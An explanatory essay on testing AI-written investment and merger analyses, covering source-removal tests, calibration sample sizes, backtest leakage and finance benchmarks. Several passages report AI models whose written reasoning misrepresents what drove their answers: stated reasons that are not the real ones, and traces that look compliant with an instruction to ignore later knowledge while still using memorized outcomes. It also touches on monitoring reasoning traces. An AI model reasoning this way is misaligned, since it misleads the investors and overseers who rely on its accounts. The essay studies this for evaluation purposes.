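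OpenAI's results come from tests of its own models, but outsiders who have access to the traces can repeat some of the work. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

### What a reader can test

An investor with no access to traces or activations can still rerun the analysis without one of its sources. Suppose the memo calls a report by the regulator's staff decisive for clearance. The investor gives the system a fixed folder of documents, turns off web search so it can't find the report elsewhere, and asks for the probability of clearance twice, once with the report in the folder and once without it.

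| | Probability changes | Probability stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Memo cites the source | The source had an influence, as the memo claims | The source may be decoration, or another document may contain the same facts |
| Memo does not cite the source | The source had an influence that the memo leaves out | No sign of influence |

One run of each version isn't enough, because the probability can vary between runs. If its standard deviation is ten points, an investor needs about 20 runs of each version to distinguish a difference of just over six points from chance. Testing more documents also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which can approach 40% with ten documents and the usual 5% threshold. If two documents contain the same fact, removing only one may change nothing, so the investor should remove both together.

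Removing the staff report shows that something in it mattered, but not that the stated reason did. The system may have reacted to the report's confident tone instead of its finding about regional sales. *Position* (2026) describes a more precise test, which is to change the factor presented as decisive in the chain and see whether the answer changes as the chain implies. The investor could edit only that finding, so that the two companies overlap in their largest region. If the probability of clearance stays at 0.8, the memo's explanation is probably wrong. The investor can test their own influence the same way, by running the analysis once with an enthusiastic request and once with a neutral one.

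Asking the system what influenced it is less useful. OpenAI found that follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint, made its behaviour easier to monitor, but much of the benefit came from the new reasoning traces, and the answers alone helped less.

None of these tests can show that a memo's account is complete. An investor can remove only the influences that occur to them, and can't remove what the model learned in training, such as a general bias in the buyer's favour. The tests also don't show whether the conclusion is right. A system that responds to each document exactly as its memo describes can still rely on a false one, as the forecasting model did with the planted articles.

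To estimate how much the regulator's request in March changes the system's forecast, the investor can run the analysis several times with the request in the folder and several times without it, then compare the forecasts. This works even if the reasons in the original memo had nothing to do with its forecast of 0.8.

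## Whether enough conclusions can be scored

A long track record is especially valuable when the written reasons may not be the real ones. But building one requires many known outcomes, and a conclusion about the next 12 months can't be scored until the year is over.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a system states 70% for every conclusion, and only 60% of its conclusions come true. Out of ten memos, about six will be right instead of seven, a difference that luck can easily produce. By the usual convention, a test should raise a false alarm about a calibrated system only 5% of the time, and should catch the overconfident system 80% of the time. The number of independent outcomes it needs is then

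(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 172.

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for those two rates, and the square roots measure how much a single outcome varies. Of 172 conclusions, a calibrated system would get about 120 right and the overconfident one about 103. The evaluator flags possible overconfidence if 108 or fewer are right, and possible underconfidence if 133 or more are.

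Memos written in the same period are rarely independent. Comparing a share with its sector index removes the sector's overall rise or fall, but a jump in interest rates could still hurt every buyer that borrowed heavily. If the memos come in groups of 20 exposed to the same market movement, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many memos, or about 500.

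| True share, when the system states 70% | Independent outcomes needed | Outcomes needed in groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | about 130 |
| 60% | 172 | about 500 |
| 65% | 676 | about 1,960 |

An investor can therefore find out fairly quickly if the conclusions a system rates 70% likely are right only half the time, but needs far longer to tell a good system from a slightly overconfident one.

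Writing more memos in the same period hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.1, even 1,000 memos exposed to the same market movement provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The evaluator needs memos from different periods, and if 20 are written each quarter, collecting 500 takes more than six years. That estimate is optimistic, because 12-month conclusions from neighbouring quarters cover mostly the same months.

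When outcomes move together, the wrong system can also top a ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hidden fair coin decides whether all later tosses land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Any two tosses then correlate at 0.11, about the same as the memos above. A forecaster who can't see the hidden coin should say 50% for every toss. A rival who always says 67% has a worse average logarithmic score (0.75 against 0.69, where lower is better), but over a long series of tosses will almost certainly win if the hidden coin has made heads more likely. Among many AI systems scored over a single year, the winner may likewise have bet heavily on the right trend.

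Some published comparisons use far fewer outcomes. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that an earlier finding that a crowd of LLMs rivals a human crowd was based on only 30 questions. With 30 outcomes, the calibration test above would reliably detect only gaps of about 24 points or more. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) used 100 resolved prediction markets to compare five ways of organising AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6. No difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

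When a new model version is released, the investor may have to start counting scored conclusions again. The old record is a reasonable starting guess if the new version is similar, but the investor needs new outcomes to find out whether its calibration is similar. A developer can release several versions before a 12-month conclusion resolves, so by the time the investor has scored enough conclusions to judge one version, it may no longer be in use.

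### Why backtests don't fill the gap

In a backtest, the evaluator gives the new model the documents that were available before, say, 500 past mergers, asks for a memo on each, and scores the conclusions the same day. This could solve both problems, but it is hard to make sure the model has no information about what happened next. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways such information can leak in.

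The choice of questions can give away the answers in a backtest. Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question written as if in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth II live to 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be settled by 2025 only if it was no. A model with access to the test date can therefore rule out "yes" without any forecasting. Similarly, "Will this company go bankrupt before 2030?" can have a settled answer in 2026 only if the company has already gone bankrupt. Paleka and colleagues found that the date gave away the answer to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another.

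Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related fault, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the specific wording suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind, without giving it any news. It answered more than 80% of new yes-or-no questions correctly, when guessing would have got 50%, but only 55% of questions from Metaculus.

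Questions based on news articles can also leave out some of the worst investment outcomes. Journalists write less about a company after it shuts down, so the test probably won't include a question about its revenue two quarters later, which would be zero.

Search tools can also leak later information, even when the evaluator restricts them by date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US electoral politics, although the date had no special link with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The search engine was ranking old pages using an association formed later. Some pages also carry the wrong date or include later updates. Financial databases can leak in the same way. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures, so a model asked to assess Enron as of 2000 could receive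 the corrected ones.

Finally, a model's training data may include events after its official cutoff, the date at which the data supposedly end. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't be sure that later data had leaked into its training, because in October newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting.

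Paleka and colleagues show that these faults make a high score hard to trust, though not that correcting them would lower any particular system's score. *AI forecasting in 2026* also gives backtests less weight than live tournaments as evidence that AI matches superforecasters. A low score is easier to interpret because leaked information usually helps. If a system writes poor memos about past mergers even with this advantage, an investor has good reason to avoid it.

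The safest backtest uses only events after the model's cutoff, but that period is short for a new model. GPT-5.5's documented cutoff is December 2025, so this kind of backtest isn't possible for its 12-month conclusions until the end of 2026. Until then, an evaluator can use it only for shorter forecasts.

### Telling a model to forget

Evaluators could also instruct the model to use only what it could have known on the date of the memo. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on nine models with 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments, telling every model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so the models might remember the answers. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff.

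If the instruction had worked fully, the models should have done equally well on both sets. Without it, they did much better on the older questions, and the instruction removed 48% of that advantage. The failure was sometimes obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the parliaments that had ratified the accession and gave a probability of 100%.

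Usually, though, the written reasoning contained no sign of a leak. The table shows how much better the Brier scores were on the older questions with the instruction in place, and how many reasoning traces contained no reference to later events.

| Models | Advantage, direct answer | Advantage, written reasoning | Clean traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained for reasoning | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8% |
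| Six others | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2% |

The reasoning models kept the larger advantage although their traces looked slightly cleaner. Li and colleagues suggest that training taught these models to write reasoning that follows the instruction but still leads to the memorized answer. They did not test that explanation, and the three models might instead have memorized more. Either way, an investor can't certify a backtest by finding nothing suspicious in the traces.

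The older questions don't seem to have been easier, since human forecasters on Metaculus scored about the same on both sets, 0.232 and 0.243. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

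The instruction worked better on business questions, where it removed 91% of the advantage and left 0.010, than on politics and geopolitics, where it removed only 33% and left 0.111. Knowledge of famous events is probably harder to suppress, so the instruction may work fairly well for an obscure merger and badly for a widely reported one.

### Measuring the leak

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried to measure leakage so that an evaluator can subtract it. The usual check compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. They compared earlier and later questions in the same way for five leading models, but used only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have been in its training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative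 to the human crowd. This gap came from recency, because a model's training data is more informative about the months close to its cutoff. That advantage is legitimate, but an auditor would have called it leakage.

They prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate leakage from recency, however many questions an evaluator scores. An outside reference can. One kind is a comparison model that has not seen any of the outcomes and whose knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. Here is an invented example, with Brier scores before and after the tested model's cutoff:

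| Model | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Clean comparison model | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The comparison model's increase of 0.02 can't be leakage, so the evaluator attributes the remaining 0.03 of the tested model's increase to leakage and adjusts its backtest score from 0.15 to 0.18. The other kind of reference is the cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff suggests that the model had memorised outcomes from before that date. This comparison measures only the leakage close to the cutoff.

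Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score. Suppose a forecast made without that memory would be 60% and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.04. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true outcome reduces its Brier score by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). Leakage therefore improves scores most where a forecaster without it would have been badly wrong, and those surprises are what an investor most wants a backtest to include.

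To test the method, Zhang and Stadie planted leakage. They trained two copies of one model on the same text, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions included the outcomes for only one copy. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The test at the cutoff found the leak at the right date but estimated its size at 0.052, when the true average was 0.024. Most of the documents reported that something had not happened, which biased the model towards "no" and made its later forecasts worse too.

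Among commercial models, the clearest sign of leakage was a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff, measured against forecasts that related models had made in real time. But only 60 questions came before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models found no significant jump. Failing to find leakage is also weak evidence that there was none, because these comparisons could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. Superforecasters led GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench by only 0.020 in October 2025, so a backtest could pass this audit and still contain enough leakage to reverse such a comparison.

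### Conclusions that resolve late

Some strategic assessments look ahead 10 or 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The researchers chose two kinds of change that are rare, countries acquiring nuclear weapons and borders moving. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

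*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up on the same data, reports how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. On 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists had an AUROC of 0.97 and generalists 0.89. On borders, every group reached at least 0.75. People can therefore sometimes forecast decades ahead much better than chance, though the follow-up suggests that the questions were relatively easy and the forecasters unusually good. A high AUROC also doesn't show that forecasts were calibrated. Whether a share beats an index changes far more often than a border does. Even a long list of countries may contain few independent outcomes, because the collapse of communism soon after 1988 redrew many borders at once.

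Waiting doesn't always produce a score either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that historical long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge. It adds that even a precise forecast can become uncheckable, for example because nobody reliably measures the quantity any more. The merger memo's question about cost savings could become impossible to score if the buyer stopped reporting them.

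### Conclusions that depend on a condition

A conditional forecast is void if its condition doesn't occur, so conditional claims take longer to test. The memo's savings occur only about half the time, so an evaluator needs about 340 memos to get 172 scorable forecasts of what the shares do "given the savings". If the condition is a rival bid, which occurs in 5% of mergers, the evaluator needs 3,440 memos.

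Even an accurate conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what, since a strong economy may help both the savings from a merger and the shares. In an invented example of 1,000 completed mergers, half happen in a strong economy and half in a weak one, and the savings have no effect on the shares.

| Economy | Savings arrive | Of these, shares beat the index | Savings fall short | Of these, shares beat the index |
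|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 450 | 315 (70%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Weak | 250 | 100 (40%) | 250 | 100 (40%) |
| All | 700 | 415 (59%) | 300 | 135 (45%) |

The shares beat the index 59% of the time when the savings arrive and 45% of the time when they don't. These figures closely match the memo's 60% and the 45% assumed earlier for mergers whose plan fails. Pressing the management to cut costs would not change the odds, but an investor might conclude from these figures that it would raise them by 14 points. Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the chance of Y when X is seen to happen, and P(Y | do(X)) for the chance of Y when somebody makes X happen. In the example, P(Y | X) is 59% and P(Y | do(X)) is 55%, the rate for all 1,000 mergers.

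Asking separately about strong and weak economies shows that the savings don't matter. Alexander describes extending this approach to many variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method can't correct for a variable that nobody thought to include.

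FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* limits causal forecasts to decisions that one person will make soon and cannot easily undo, and for which the forecaster has the full context. The reasoning seems sound, because a system that already knows everything an investor knows learns nothing new about the economy from the investor's choice. But we can observe only what follows from the option the investor chose, so nobody can score the forecast for the other option.

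### Replaying the world

In the strategy game Freeciv, an evaluator can see both options play out. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark based on the game. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts later events, such as whether a civilisation's treasury will exceed a given amount at turn 240. For causal questions, the researchers have so far tried two changes to a saved game: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold.

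The causal results are only a demonstration. In one check, wording a question as a conditional without changing anything in the game barely affected Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (0.165 against 0.169). With the switch to a republic, the score was 0.360. This suggests the model was responding to the change and not just to the wording, but it doesn't show that it understood the effect of becoming a republic. The benchmark doesn't yet include ordinary conditional questions, so it can't measure whether models confuse them with causal ones.

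The ordinary forecasts already show that accuracy is lower for more distant events. Across nine models, the average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. The two longer-range scores are worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they had no trouble reading the report.

Lee and colleagues also propose replaying the same starting position many times with different random events. An evaluator could then check a single forecast of 70% against how often the event happens over hundreds of replays, instead of collecting hundreds of separate forecasts. The rankings of 30 models in Freeciv and on ForecastBench's dataset questions correlated at 0.43, so the two skills overlap somewhat. But the game's rules never change and its opponents follow fixed programs, whereas a regulator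 or a rival bidder can adapt.

### Scoring something sooner

For real mergers, the investor can score the memo's intermediate claims while waiting for its conclusion to resolve. If the memo's probabilities are right, about three of its four steps will resolve on average, and the regulator's decision may come within months. These outcomes can show that a system misjudges regulators or lenders, but they can't prove that its conclusions are calibrated, because a conclusion, like the memo's 75%, may not follow from its steps.

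Checking so many claims usually requires automation, which introduces errors. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1–5% when an AI search tool determines the answers. If the tool gets 5% of yes-or-no outcomes wrong, events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will appear to happen 68% of the time.

An early indicator is an event that would change the probability of the memo's conclusion but isn't part of its argument. Suppose the savings have a 70% chance of reaching their target, and there is a 60% chance that by June the buyer will name the factories it will close. If it names them, the probability of reaching the target rises to 85%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 47.5%. Learning which happened would lower the expected Brier score for the savings forecast from 0.210 to 0.176. An indicator that moved the probability by only one point either way would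 lower the score by 0.0001, so it would hardly be worth checking.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding useful indicators by asking experts for a small network of linked questions. According to Metaculus, the study involved 21 AI experts and skilled general forecasters. The long-term question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The study identified four nearer-term questions as the most informative, and forecasters could then estimate the long-term risk with and without the event in each question.

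The weak point is the link between the indicator and the conclusion. The 85% and 47.5% above are also forecasts, and a system could predict the factory announcement correctly but be wrong about what it means for savings. People disagree about such links too. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that people worried about AI and sceptics mostly wanted different indicators. The worried group's best indicators tended to concern research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Investors may likewise disagree about whether an indicator should change their minds about a merger.

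An evaluator can also ask many short-term questions that bear on the long-term one, such as whether the buyer will keep its largest customers this quarter or refinance its debt by March. This produces a track record much faster, but it assumes that skill on the short-term questions carries over to the long-term one. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups had given very different estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100, and their short-term scores don't show which group to believe.

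*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive", and proposes reciprocal scoring to help judge which short questions are informative. Like consistency checks on long-range forecasts, reciprocal scoring avoids the wait but doesn't show whether the forecasts are right. To find out whether short-term skill carries over to merger memos, researchers have to score the same systems on both short-term questions and 12-month conclusions, which still means waiting for the 12-month results. They can run a first test immediately in Freeciv, by checking whether the models that forecast best 30 turns ahead also forecast best 210 turns ahead.

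## What tests on financial and strategic analyses have found

To test an AI system's merger memos properly, an evaluator would collect a few hundred from different years and score each conclusion 12 months later. Published tests are smaller or measure something other than whether the advice was right. Most concern finance. Some compare AI-written investment reports with professional ones, some grade documents that a banker might use, and some let AI systems trade shares.

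### AI investment reports against professional ones

In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase started with 100 reports on 25 large US companies, written by professional analysts at two financial firms, labeled Firm A and Firm B. The researchers then had four "deep research" agents, AI systems that search the web and write long reports, cover the same companies and quarters in each firm's format.

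The test used all three kinds of measure. An LLM judge graded the writing, the researchers scored forecasts against outcomes, and other LLM calls checked claims against their cited sources. The source check does not require a known outcome.

The judge, GPT-5, graded comprehensiveness, assumptions, coherence and analytical depth from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). These are the averages:

| Writer | Firm A's format | Firm B's format |
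|---|---|---|
| Professional analysts | 2.84 | 1.96 |
| Gemini (Google) | 2.31 | 1.78 |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 1.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 1.57 |
| Grok (xAI) | 2.02 | 1.55 |

The professionals came first in both formats. But the two firms differed more from each other than either did from the best agent, so "professional standard" is an imprecise benchmark.

Some of the agents' faults would matter to an investor. One professional report valued a company's shares at $175 if things went badly and $266 if they went well, while an AI report gave a single target of $210. Another AI report assumed revenue would grow 8% a year, but its own table implied 9.9%. Haque and colleagues suspect that the agents research each section separately and don't reconcile the results.

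For the financial forecasts, the researchers divided the gap between the forecast and actual figures by the average of the two. A forecast of 110 when the true figure is 90 has an error of 20%. These are the average errors in Firm A's format:

| Forecast | Firm A | Best agent | Worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.6% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation | 6.6% | 10.8% | 38.6% |
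| Operating income | 5.3% | 16.8% | 29.9% |
| Net income | 7.4% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| Free cash flow | 51.9% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| Earnings per share | 27.6% | 27.2% | 39.1% |

Firm A was clearly better on the first four lines, but its overall lead is doubtful. Haque and colleagues report an overall error of 17.1% for Firm A and 17.5% for Grok, whereas a plain average of the six lines gives 18.3% for Firm A and 17.1% for Grok. Firm A's error on free cash flow is so large that the firm may use a different definition of the term from the one used in scoring. Of these quantities, Firm B forecast only earnings per share and revenue. It was far more accurate than any agent on earnings per share, but less accurate than three of the four agents on revenue.

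The agents that wrote better reports did not make more accurate forecasts. In Firm A's format, Grok tied for the lowest quality grade but had the smallest forecast errors, while Gemini had the highest grade and the second-largest errors. Four agents are too few to establish a pattern, but an investor shouldn't assume that the best-written report has the most accurate forecasts.

The buy and sell recommendations are harder to interpret. After six months, Firm A's recommendations had been right 53% of the time, compared with 62–77% for the agents using Firm A's format. Firm B's had been right 83% of the time, compared with 62–75% for the agents using Firm B's format. A "buy" counted as right if the share price rose at all, even if the whole market rose further. Each rate is based on at most 50 reports, before "hold" recommendations are excluded. Haque and colleagues also give two different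 six-month figures for OpenAI's agent in Firm A's format, 76.9% and 66.7%.

In Firm A's format, the firm's price targets exceeded the actual price after three months by an average of 8%, and the agents' targets exceeded it by 10–34%. The test didn't score probabilities, so it can't show how well the firm or the agents estimated the uncertainty of their targets.

### What checking the claims showed

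The AI reports contained roughly 20 to 30 checkable claims each, most of them numbers. In Firm A's format, the cited source supported 86% of the claims by OpenAI's agent, 76% of Perplexity's, 70% of Gemini's and 53% of Grok's, even though Grok's forecasts were the most accurate.

An unsupported claim can still be true. One report gave the correct price of a takeover but cited a web page that had never existed. Professional reports often have no citations to check, so GPT-5.2 searched the web for evidence instead. It found support for 76% of Firm A's claims and classed about 5% as wrong, some only because of rounding or conflicting sources. These rates can't be compared directly with those from checking citations, because the two procedures differ too much.

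Like other factuality scores, these checks would catch a false revenue figure in the merger memo but not a bad estimate of the merger's cost savings.

The agents may also have had an advantage, because they wrote their reports after the professionals had published, and sometimes after the company had announced its results. The only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt to ignore later information. Nearly all their citations complied with it, but as in other backtests, that doesn't rule out leakage. The most convincing finding in the study is that the agents' income forecasts were weaker despite this possible advantage.

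### When LLM judges and experts disagree

The quality grades are reliable only if the judge is. Haque and colleagues had eight experts grade 32 of the AI reports and measured how often three LLM judges agreed with the experts when comparing pairs of reports.

| Writer of the reports | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 45% | 30% |
| Gemini | 85% | 45% | 45% |
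| Grok | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 75% | 60% | 0% |
| All | 80% | 54% | 31% |

Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts half the time on Grok's reports and never on Perplexity's. An evaluator who used Sonnet 4 as the judge without checking its agreement with experts could have ranked the agents wrongly. The researchers chose GPT-5 because it did best on this small sample, so its agreement with the experts might be somewhat lower on new reports.

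In one study, LLMs' ratings of start-up pitches correlated with those of venture capitalists. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) points out that even perfect agreement would show only that the LLMs share the investors' taste, because without data on outcomes, both groups might be making the same mistake.

### A score for bankers' documents

Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, proposes a way to grade AI-written documents for investment banking. Ahuja is an independent researcher who also works in investment banking at director level, and designed the score around the faults that make bankers, analysts and compliance staff reject a document. It has seven dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5:

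- factual accuracy;
- whether a reader can trace claims to their sources;
- whether the numbers agree;
- completeness;
- whether the document avoids unsupported additions;
- usefulness for a decision;
- how easily a person can review it.

Ahuja had four models do five kinds of task. In one, they looked for past deals comparable to the software company Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys and explained which was most relevant. Four LLM judges graded all 104 outputs on seven dimensions, and the headline score is the plain average across those dimensions.

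| Model | Average score from four judges |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.15 |

All four judges ranked Llama last but disagreed about the order of the other three. Across the 20 combinations of task and model, the rank correlation between two judges ranged from 0.94 for two Claude models to 0.03 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An investor can use the score to identify a clearly weaker model, but not to choose among the leading three.

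No human graded any of the outputs, so even the claim that the score matches what bankers want is based mainly on Ahuja's experience. Ahuja lists human grading as the most important next step.

The score also reflects only the quality of the document. Two memos on the same merger could both earn 5 on every dimension, even if one recommends buying the shares and the other recommends passing, provided each cites its sources properly and has consistent numbers. Those scores would stay the same if a regulator later blocked the deal. "Usefulness for a decision" means that a reader could act on the document without much further work, not that the action would turn out well.

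Ahuja's test has two other limits that matter for the merger memo. The models saw only about 6,000 tokens of each source document, so the test could not show whether they would overlook a loan condition 90 pages into a prospectus. Ahuja also did not test how well the models draft memos.

### Do better arguments earn more?

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, scored arguments and profits separately. Their benchmark, InvestLogicBench2026, contains 201,247 investment decisions by 151 investors, along with the events and reasoning behind each decision. Many of the investors discuss markets on YouTube.

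The researchers gave each model market events and a description of an investor, and asked for an argument and a decision. An LLM judge graded how faithfully the argument used the events and how plausible its logic was. Market prices determined the profit from the decision.

| Model | Use of events (out of 5) | Plausible logic (out of 5) | Profitable decisions | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
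| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 72% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 | 4.2 | 51% | 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 46% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 40% | 3.8% |

Better reasoning did not consistently accompany higher profit. The models' plausibility grades were nearly identical, although the highest profit was more than four times the lowest. DeepSeek-V3 used the events best and earned the most, but Qwen3-Max used them worst and earned the second most.

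Four models are too few to establish a link or rule one out. A better test would compare individual arguments, checking whether decisions backed by the more plausible half of a model's arguments earned more than its other decisions. The benchmark has enough decisions for this test.

A profit is little evidence that the argument for an investment was sound. In one worked example, Qwen3-Max recommended a Chinese share on the news that a canal was 65% complete, and the share gained 11.2%. The fund manager Cathie Wood's choice at the time, a mix of gold and US government bonds, gained 3.5%.

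Jiang and colleagues also make errors in reporting their results. They write that four of five models earned perfect outcome scores, but their results list only four models, and all four overall scores are too low to include a perfect outcome score.

### Why profit is a poor measure of reasoning

Jiang and colleagues also let several models trade US shares with $10,000 of simulated money for seven weeks from November 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained about 4.3%. The researchers see this as evidence that general ability does not carry over to investing.

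Luck could explain much of the difference. Suppose the gap between the annual returns of a portfolio of a few shares and the index has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Over seven weeks, the standard deviation would be 20 × √(7/52), or about 7.3 points. DeepSeek-V3 led the index by 9.9 points, and a portfolio picked without skill would do at least that well about 9% of the time. At least one of four such portfolios would do so about 31% of the time if they moved independently.

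Lengthening a test reduces the uncertainty in its result only slowly. If a system truly beats its index by an average of 3 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average lead over *n* years has a standard error of 10/√*n*. A 3-point lead would therefore reach the usual threshold for significance only after (1.96 × 10/3)² ≈ 43 years.

Market-wide movements and risk complicate things further. A common way to separate them from skill is to fit a line to a portfolio's returns:

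*r* = *α* + *βm*,

where *r* is the portfolio's return above the interest on cash and *m* is the market's. *β* (beta) measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and *α* (alpha) is what remains. If *β* is 1.3 and the market gains 10%, exposure to the market alone produces a 13% gain. A portfolio that gained 14% therefore has an alpha of 1%. Had the market fallen by 10%, the same exposure would have cost 13%. An investor who sees only the 14% can't tell good judgement from a risky bet on a rising market.

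Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, applied this method to six small and mid-size models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models traded 56 large US shares in replays of the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Wang allowed for exposure to the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners.

Chance could explain the alpha in all 91 runs. In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill.

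Changing only the random seed also changed the results, by an average of 5.2 percentage points between two runs of the same model. The best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a leaderboard based on one run of each could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

Wang also found that the agents favoured companies with positive news, but the news score had almost no correlation (0.004) with returns over the next five days. Two models earned as much without headlines as with them. A trading agent could therefore write a sensible paragraph about the news, and act on it, without earning any more as a result.

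These findings don't show that AI-written merger memos are worthless. A year of returns is too short to detect a small alpha, the largest US companies are among the hardest to price more accurately than the market does, and Wang didn't test any company's most capable model. The agents also made quick weekly decisions instead of writing long analyses.

More favourable results have similar problems. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that AI agents can profit in live markets, often beating a buy-and-hold strategy. But one agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −38.7% to 21.9% depending on the model behind it, and no model or agent was consistently best. In *The New Quant*, Fu (2025) surveys more than fifty studies and finds evidence that LLMs' readings of news and company statements can predict returns in some settings. Fu adds that the studies are inconsistent in how they prevent leakage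 and report trading costs.

Details such as how a test matches headlines to prices can turn a loss into a profit. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share after good headlines and bet against it after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date alone, but lost 0.07% per trade when it could act only after each headline had appeared.

*StockBench* (2025) and *LiveTradeBench* (2025) conclude, like Jiang and colleagues, that good results on ordinary tests don't reliably carry over to trading. That may be true, but returns over a few weeks or months depend so much on luck that they would correlate weakly even with real investing skill.

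These trading tests all score outcomes as sums of money rather than as yes-or-no events with stated probabilities, so they don't measure calibration. For the merger memo, scoring the 75% probability with the Brier score is more informative than calculating the profit, because profit also depends on how many shares the investor bought.

### Ranking new ventures

The strongest result on strategic judgement comes from a draft paper by Csaszar and colleagues. They took 30 US technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and asked which would raise more. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew the final totals.

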